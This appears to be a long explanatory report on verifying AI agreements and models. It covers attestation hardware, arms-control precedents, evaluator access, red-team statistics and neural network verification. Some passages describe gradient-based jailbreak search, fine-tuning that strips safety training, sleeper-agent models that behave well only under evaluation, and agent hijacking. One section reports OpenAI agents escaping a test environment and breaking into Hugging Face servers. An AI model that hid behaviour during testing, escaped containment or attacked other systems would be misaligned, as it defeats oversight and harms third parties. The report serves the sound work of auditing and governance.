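The field is small, but interest is growing. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (Milton, August 2026) estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on it full-time and that total spending on tools for international agreements had been under £15 million. Milton runs Amodo and wants government support for this work, but *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes a small group of engineers. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the development of such tools.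 *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Lucid, which has 15 staff, raised $13 million in November.

David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes on the forum LessWrong and disclaims any expertise, concluded on 1 December in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, and the tools would let them reopen later. The pilots support this view. Hardware can already check an audit of a small model, but the claim that it will check a frontier data centre sooner than proofs can is still a forecast.

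### Chip makers, tampering and hidden sites

Researchers have published physical attacks on enclaves, and *AViD Workshop 2026* says current products offer limited protection against sophisticated ones. Supporters propose adding more defences, including enclosures that record tampering and guards who watch the machines. Attestation also identifies the firmware, so a checker can reject a version with a known flaw.

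An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip, since whoever controls the signing keys could vouch for a false measurement. A regulator in California may be content to rely on Amazon or Nvidia, but a foreign government that sees them as arms of a rival state will not. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several makers so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. That makes a false result harder to fake, but it gives a thief more chances, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights.

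Hidden data centres are a harder problem, because a developer could obey the rules in a monitored building and break them elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues leave hidden data centres out of scope, and Lucid says it cannot verify what happens on computers that lack its equipment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and track AI chips to enforce the limit. An article in War on the Rocks points out that a large cluster needs thousands of advanced chips and a lot of power and cooling, and depends on a concentrated supply chain, all of which leave traces.

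Tracking may miss chips that were sold before it began or smuggled since. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, want at least six layers of verification, including protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence surveillance. Inspectors would also need a legal right to enter sites. These layers would make a hidden site riskier to run, but nobody could prove that none exists.

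Chips designed for verification from the start might do better than added equipment, but new AI hardware takes years to reach data centres. The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore uses parts that are already on sale. These are meant to be installed within weeks or months and to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware they monitor, ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet shown that a full-size data centre can meet those targets.

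### Three inspections or seven

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states may refuse to sign an agreement on AI if they can't check whether others keep it. Arms control negotiators have long faced the same difficulty. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. According to the article in War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven.

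Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Each additional inspection would have reduced the chance of an undetected test and given the inspectors another opportunity to spy. The governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they never reached agreement on inspections. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

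Physicists later looked for ways to let inspectors verify warheads without learning their secrets. Before a country dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors need to know that it is genuine, but a sharp scan would reveal its design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in 2014 in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*.

In their method, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to an array of detectors, which count the neutrons that arrive at each point. Those counts would form an image, so the host country secretly loads each detector in advance with enough counts that a genuine warhead brings them all to about the same total. Suppose the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at a certain point. The host loads that detector with 700. The inspectors see 1,000 everywhere, apart from random variation, and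 learn nothing about the design. A fake that lets 400 neutrons through at that point produces 1,100, so the inspectors can tell it isn't genuine.

The host could cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake warhead. To guard against this, the inspectors choose at random which detectors to use with which warhead. They also include a warhead they have good reason to think is genuine, such as one they picked from a deployed missile. Detectors loaded to match a fake would give the wrong totals for the genuine warhead.

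Inspectors might feel more confident if they could also see the numbers loaded in advance, but they could then subtract those numbers from the totals and recover the image, which would reveal the whole design. The method shows that two warheads match, much as a commitment shows that a served model matches an approved one, but it does not show how either warhead would perform.

### What monitoring would tell a rival

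Data centres and missile silos are both large and visible, but data centres are harder to inspect because they may serve customers, scientists and the military at once, whereas a silo has one purpose. Fermenters pose the same problem, since they can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise computing power and which sites do national-security work.

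Even a series of bare compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially to an analyst who combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. A rival can also store the reports and study them later with better AI. The article therefore calls for channels that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side confirm what was collected. Cankaya and colleagues' optical splitter is an attempt to do this for one cable. It is not known whether anyone can do it for a whole country against a hostile state.

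Rival states may not need certainty. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that a state which breaks an agreement wants to keep the breach secret. If cheating would bring a gain G, discovery would cost L, and the chance of discovery is q, the state has no reason to cheat when

q × L > G

Even moderately good monitoring can satisfy this condition if being caught would hurt the cheater enough. The condition may fail if a state expects cheating to give it a lasting lead in AI, because G is then enormous. War on the Rocks similarly argues that a country that expects a small lead to become permanent gains little from joining an agreement to warn its rival.

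Evidence of a violation also has to be convincing. A hardware fault may cause a hash mismatch, so a cheat could blame a fault for a real violation. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch and how much to disclose at each stage. Britain studied a similar problem between 1988 and 1990 by holding mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. Milton proposes holding similar mock inspections at data centres.

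### Proposals for the United States and China

Writers in both countries think checks that protect secrets could help. An article in Lawfare argues that each state could run agreed code on its private data and show the other only a verifiable result. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and notes that cryptography can prove such facts without exposing the weights.

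The choice of hardware will be contentious. Free Times traces Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology to an episode in 2025, when Nvidia faced a rebuke after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that in 2026 a House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to include location tracking. Chinese officials have little reason to accept an American chip's signature as neutral evidence, which favours designs that don't require both sides to trust the same chip.

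*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, examines how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that somebody can check. Its twelve authors, from the United States, China and elsewhere, discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which correspond roughly to examination by people, mathematical proof and the monitoring of chips and data centres. They treat these approaches as complementary, which makes sense because taps can't show whether a model is dangerous and evaluators can't watch a data centre around the clock. They also consider how the two countries could develop tools that both trust, and they caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

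Each government would also need an institution with the authority to check the other's claims. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies with a stake in AI safety, but finds none with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models. It predicts that talks between the two countries will take at least one or two years and produce several layers of technical and political contacts instead of a single arms-control treaty.

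## The case for giving outside evaluators confidential access

Zero-knowledge proofs and sealed hardware are ways of checking a model without letting outsiders see it. Some people argue instead that a few outsiders should see it and be bound to secrecy, as accountants and bank examiners are. The regulator would send evaluators to study the 400-billion-parameter model and its training records, and the evaluators would publish their conclusions but not the developer's secrets.

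In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued for giving outside evaluators more access because audits that rely on sending prompts and reading replies miss too much. At the time, outside audits of the leading models consisted almost entirely of this. They also want every audit to disclose how much access the auditors had, because readers can't interpret the result without knowing that.

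### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it adds for the regulator's question about refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to chosen prompts | Examples of requests that the model refuses or answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Signs of how close the model came to answering |
| White-box | Weights, internal calculations and the ability to retrain the model | A much stronger search for failures, and evidence of hidden knowledge |
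| De facto white-box | The same tools, run on the developer's servers without copying the weights | Nearly the same, with less risk of theft |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | The origin of a fault, and whether the developer knew about it |

Black-box tests can't separate the model from the software around it. If the developer's filter blocks every request for help with a cyberattack, the evaluator sees only refusals, although the model behind the filter might have answered.

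An evaluator with the weights can search for failures more systematically. They can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. An attack program can use the gradients to find replacement words that would make a harmful reply more likely, swap them into the prompt and repeat. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are secret, came from running this kind of search on an openly available model and trying the resulting prompts on them.

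White-box access also lets the evaluator fine-tune a copy of the model. Training on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training. If a model starts explaining how to carry out a cyberattack after a little retraining, its safety training had probably suppressed the knowledge without removing it. This matters when customers can fine-tune the model or someone might steal it.

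Access to a model's internal calculations can even provide evidence that the model is not using certain information. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. Black-box tests can only compare replies. With white-box access, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is less likely to be using that information. This isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

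Evaluators with access to training records can check whether test questions were in the training data, or whether the people who rated the model's answers came from an unrepresentative group. Outside researchers who examined widely used datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. With internal test results, evaluators can avoid repeating the developer's work and see how the developer responded to unfavorable results.

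*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that evaluators need at least black-box access, because it shows how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than stronger access. Casper and colleagues would probably agree, since they want white-box methods in addition to ordinary tests. Access to the weights gives an evaluator much better tools for finding counterexamples, but neither kind of method proves that the model refuses every request in the class.

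### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose the regulator tests the model with 500 secret requests, perhaps inside an enclave, and the model refuses all of them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate the strength of this evidence. If the model would help with a fraction p of such requests, the chance that n independent tests find no harmful reply is (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for recomputation.

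| True rate of harmful replies | Chance that 500 tests find none | Tests needed to reduce that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The regulator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 167. That is useful for common failures, but a model that receives a million such requests could still give nearly 6,000 harmful replies. Kaur compared eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. All but one were big enough to detect a rate of 1 in 100 with this confidence, and none was big enough for 1 in 1,000.

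Real tests usually provide less information than the formula suggests. If the 500 requests consist of 25 variations on each of 20 templates, and the correlation within a template is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 147 independent requests. The test may also differ from real use. Kaur found that the prompts in two leading suites had little in common with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts might resemble real attacks more closely, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

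Developers often leave out the figures an outsider would need. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful answer to four of 328 test prompts, but it had sampled five replies to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one measure with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

Kaur also says that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true when the question is which of two failure rates is more likely. At a rate of 1 in 100, a test of 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so a single one suggests that the true rate is lower. But the regulator in the example wants the model to refuse every request, and one failure is enough to show that it doesn't.

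A regulator can get better evidence by running more prompts or by having experts attack the model. Suppose a team of expert attackers would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe and the team fails to break it, the odds fall to 1 to 9. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would instead break 85 per cent of safe models, its failure would only reduce the odds to 2 to 3.

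This is a good argument for white-box access if the access helps attackers tell safe models from unsafe ones. But Kaur's percentages are illustrative. To get real ones, evaluators would have to measure how often their methods succeed on models already known to be unsafe, and developers almost never report such figures.

### When the model may be hiding something

The calculation assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers trained models to act safely during evaluation but harmfully under certain conditions in use. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues more generally that a test can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but can't set an upper limit unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can imitate one that lacks the ability.

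Memorised test questions cause a similar problem without any deception. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) proves that if a developer may have trained on the test samples, black-box evaluation works only when nearly all the inputs that matter come from a small set, which isn't true of requests in ordinary language. Talwar also shows that letting the evaluator send extra questions helps in some cases. Access to the training data would help more directly, since the evaluator could search it for the test questions.

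Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that evaluators need to look inside the model to check for hidden aims and deception. They cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover an objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. In another experiment, simple classifiers that read a model's activations caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

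Those figures are impressive, but rare failures remain hard to find. If 100 of a million replies are deceptive, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest replies will flag 95 deceptive replies and about 10,000 honest ones. The researchers also knew which replies were deceptive when they measured the classifier's accuracy, which an evaluator of a new model doesn't know.

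Seth and Sankarapu accept that no single technique is reliable enough. They propose a pilot that would combine three kinds of evidence for a narrow claim, such as that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons:

1. A classifier predicts from the activations whether a prompt is one that the model should refuse.
2. Evaluators disable parts of the model to find out which ones the refusals depend on.
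3. They compare the model before and after safety training to see whether those parts developed during that training.

The evaluators would repeat the developer's analysis in an enclave and publish the outcome even if it failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the first two steps are feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for a model as large as the regulator's. They also concede that a developer could train a model to produce the expected internal patterns even if those patterns aren't what makes it safe.

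### The audit gap

Many rules on AI call for evidence that outsiders can't check. Seth and Sankarapu call this the audit gap. They rank access on a five-level scale: behavioural tests, documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access, and checks by state officials with statutory powers. For each rule, A is the level that the accepted evidence presupposes, and V is the level that independent evaluators can routinely obtain. There is a gap if

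V < A

They rated 21 laws, guidelines and other schemes green, amber or red. Green means that outsiders can already check the evidence, amber means that they could with special access arrangements, and red means that the necessary access is not in use on any significant scale.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | |
| Partly green, partly amber | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Amber | 16 | The EU AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models; China's rules on generative AI; developers' own safety frameworks |
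| Red | 3 | The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems; California's SB 53; its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047 |
| Not rated | 1 | A United Nations resolution |

The paper's discussion mentions four red schemes, apparently because it counts SB 1047 twice. Singapore's scheme does best because it mostly requires properties that tests can show, such as meeting a stated limit on bias.

The ratings don't quite follow the definition. Eight of the amber schemes accept purely behavioural evidence, which outsiders can already obtain, so by the definition they should be green. The ratings make more sense as judgements about whether anyone could check the safety claims behind each scheme. SB 53, for example, is rated red because tests and documents can't show that a model has no hidden aims, even though the law asks companies to report on their risk assessments rather than prove this.

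Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 schemes against the legal texts. They are also wrong that SB 53 has no civil penalties, since it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. These problems weaken the table as a survey of the law, but they don't affect the underlying argument that a test can't rule out a property the model can hide.

### What regulators may demand

The EU's AI Act already lets officials obtain much of this evidence. Under Articles 91 and 92, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets. The Act therefore allows roughly the kind of confidential examination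 that Casper and colleagues want, although it doesn't say how deep the technical access must go.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI also give officials broad powers. Companies must explain the source, size and labelling of their training data and how their algorithms work. They must also provide any technical help inspectors need, and inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential. Seth and Sankarapu put these checks at the top of their access scale but warn against comparing them directly with independent audits, because the state does the checking.

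American law relies more on disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Lawfare notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act protect smaller laboratories by tying their provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, but California's governor vetoed it.

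At the federal level, access depends mostly on agreements with companies. OpenAI was among the first to sign one with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, and with Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI's staff used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built. They later found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. By combining them with a trick that hijacks AI agents, they built an attack that worked about half the time. This is the company's own account, but it is a good example of evaluators finding a fault that a quick test or questionnaire would have missed.

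Some people want Congress to make outside checks compulsory. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party audits and for governments to be able to block dangerous models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’*, 2026). An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports the proposed FRONTIER Act and argues that independent verification would also give insurers a basis for judging AI risks.

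### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump encouraged companies to work with an outside auditor under a voluntary accord. Six companies signed the accord, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, but it did not specify who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

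The most important evaluator so far is METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It worked inside OpenAI that summer with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and in October Anthropic gave it much broader access. The table compares the terms of access reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

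| | OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One each from METR and Redwood | Six from METR |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Restrictions | Escorts on site; devices that never left the building | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
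| Publication | A broad public summary; OpenAI received the full 61-page report | METR's own findings, which Anthropic cannot veto |
| Redactions | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them |

Anthropic's terms are better for the public, because METR can say when it disagrees with a redaction. They fall short of white-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, since METR can't see the architecture. Most other evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest will do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in that tier.

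Evaluators with confidential access can still criticize the companies they review. In May METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and announced that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For a separate study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no control over the rest of the text. This division is sensible, although a company could still block disclosure of the evidence that would make a criticism convincing.

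Scale is a more serious problem. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners that regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with access to everything a risk team reads would struggle just to keep up. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can end the arrangement.

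### The developers' case for limits

Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, even after both publicly promised them independence. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI says it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies and evaluators also discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

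The worry is reasonable, because evaluators may learn about unreleased models and training methods, and every additional organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A national laboratory or intelligence agency could offer stronger security and handle classified threats, which is an argument for giving governments more access than private evaluators. But a developer may fear that a government will use what it learns for other purposes.

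To reduce the risk, Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could develop their tests on a mock model and send the code to the developer to run on the real one. Evaluators could also use white-box tools through a restricted API, or work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, and sends them into nuclear facilities on similar terms. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and face legal penalties for misusing what they learn.

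These precedents show that secrecy and inspection can coexist. But keeping the weights on the developer's servers isn't enough to protect them, because intermediate results can reveal some of the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to object to particular requests and have someone else decide. They also point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

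The hardest disputes concern information that is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A new training method might give a company a lead over its rivals and also make its model harder to monitor. The public may not understand the risk if the company can redact the method, but rivals may copy the method if it can't. A regulator with legal powers could read the full report and publish a shorter one, while private evaluators can do this only if their contracts allow it.

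### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during an investigation of OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026) says that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the resulting public report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms.

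Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he received no details and nothing in writing, and he says talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

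OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it adds that its investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also promised to go ahead with embedding outside assessors. OpenAI has not published its evidence, citing the privacy of employment matters, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

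Either account is a problem for confidential access. If the researchers did pass on secrets, developers have reason to restrict what their staff tell evaluators. If the researchers were doing their jobs, other employees have learned that they may lose their own jobs for speaking frankly with an evaluator. Evaluators need these conversations because somebody has to explain which of thousands of documents matter.

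METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic is encouraging employees to speak to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This encouragement would be more convincing with written rules that tell employees what they may share and protect those who follow them.

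## How large a neural network can be verified

A verification tool could show that a model refuses every request in a class, which an evaluator's search can't do, but only if the tool can handle the model. The largest network in the 2026 competition for such tools was about 2,900 times smaller than the regulator's 400-billion-parameter model. Size isn't the only obstacle, because the winning tool solved every problem about that network, which classifies photographs, but failed on more than a third of the problems about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

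### Why exact answers are expensive

Most networks that tools can verify use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input to a ReLU unit is positive for every x in X, the unit passes it on unchanged, and if the input is always negative, the unit outputs zero. In both cases the tool can replace the unit with a linear function. When the input may have either sign, an exact tool must check both cases, so k such units can produce up to 2^k combinations.

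ACAS Xu is a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units. If all 300 units were undecided, there would be 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for thousands of other problems that have resisted one for decades. Their proof starts from a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the aim is to choose true or false for each letter so that every condition holds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that turn such puzzles into networks. One way to do it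 is:

1. Give the network one input per letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Values in between are allowed for now.
2. For the condition "a or b or not c", add the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). It outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
3. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these units. It reaches 1 only if every condition holds.
4. For each letter, add two units that compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1). The result is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let the second output be the sum of these results.

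The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the network's first output at least 1 and its second output zero. The network needs only c + 2v units for a puzzle with v letters and c conditions, so a tool that could quickly settle every question about ReLU networks could also quickly solve every such puzzle.

Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no method can give the right answer for every ReLU network and property in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. This worst-case limit doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify, and it doesn't rule out fast tools that sometimes return "unknown". Developers can also train networks to make verification easier. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is at least as hard for networks with the smooth functions that many language models use in place of ReLU.

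What a regulator can check also depends on whether the property is true. If it is false, the developer can hand over a counterexample, and anyone can run the network on it. Showing that a property is true may require the tool to exclude an enormous number of cases, and nobody knows how to turn every such search into a short proof. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs. Until then, the regulator has to either trust the tool or run it, and running it requires the network's weights.

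### Replacing cases with bounds

Practical tools avoid most of the cases with bound propagation, which means computing, layer by layer, limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed. The simplest version keeps a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every number in the network. For a layer y = Wx + b, the new limits are

l_y = W⁺ l_x + W⁻ u_x + b

u_y = W⁺ u_x + W⁻ l_x + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, with zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ contains the negative ones. A negative weight turns a large input into a small output, so the lower limit of y uses the upper limit of x wherever the weight is negative. The calculation costs little more than running the network twice.

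Its weakness shows up in a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that can each be anything from −1 to 1. Let

y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2, z = y1 + y2

The limits for y1 and y2 are both [−2, 2], which is correct. Adding them gives [−4, 4] for z, but z equals 2·x1, so it never leaves [−2, 2]. The interval method treats y1 and y2 as independent, even though they depend on the same inputs. They can't both be 2, because x2 would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

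This looseness compounds with depth. If the network repeats the step from x to y, the true range doubles every two layers while the computed range quadruples. The computed range is about 1,000 times too wide after 20 layers and 10^15 times too wide after 100. With such limits, even a property that holds by a wide margin would be impossible to prove.

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps formulas instead of bare numbers. It works backwards from the output to find two linear functions of the original input that enclose the network:

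A_L x + b_L ≤ f(x) ≤ A_U x + b_U

In the example, CROWN combines the formulas for y1 and y2, finds that x2 cancels, and gets exactly [−2, 2]. The method would be exact for any network without ReLU or similar functions. For an undecided ReLU unit with an input t between l and u, it has to enclose a bent line between two straight ones:

λt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

The slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts every unit's slope by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights, to make the limits as tight as it can.

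If we apply ReLU to both y1 and y2 and then add them, the sum s has a true maximum of 2. The interval method gives an upper bound of 4. The linear method bounds each unit from above by the line (y + 2)/2, and the two lines sum to x1 + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is tighter but no longer exact, because it allows each unit to output 1 when its input is 0.

A verification method can be useful even when its bounds are loose. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes that bound propagation can make silly mistakes and still works well in practice. It also discusses a theorem that for any network there is a similar one on which even the interval method gives precise answers. Constructing that network probably takes exponential work, so the theorem doesn't help a developer with a large model.

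### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose to prove a property, the tool can split the problem into cases and compute new bounds for each. Suppose the property is that s never exceeds 2.5. The linear bound of 3 doesn't prove it, so the tool splits on the sign of y1:

- If y1 is negative, its unit outputs 0. The other unit outputs at most 2, so this case is finished.
- If y1 is positive or zero, the bound is still 3, and the tool splits again on the sign of y2.
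- If y2 is also positive or zero, s equals y1 + y2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- If y2 is negative, s equals y1, which is also at most 2.

The tool needed three final cases instead of four because it didn't have to split the first one again. In a large network, a good early bound can avoid billions of cases. Given enough time, branch and bound always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, at least in exact arithmetic, but its running time is still exponential in the worst case.

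The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable slopes with branch and bound. It builds the condition for each case, such as y1 ≥ 0, into the bound calculation, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once as ordinary matrix multiplications. Vorobyov and Ilyushin list it as the winner of the annual competition from 2021 to 2024, and it won again in 2025 and 2026.

### What the tools can solve

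*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, reports that seven tools competed on 16 regular sets of problems and 9 additional ones. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular sets and 6 additional ones. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of similar price, and the best tools used a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

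α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems in 2026, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. It also solved all 245 problems in the additional sets. The table shows its results on some of the regular sets reported by Ladner and colleagues. Where time limits may have varied, the table gives the average.

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
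|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
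| Photo classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification tools have become much faster on older problems such as the ACAS Xu networks. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. The winning tool now needs about two seconds for many of these properties, although 2^300 cases are possible in theory.

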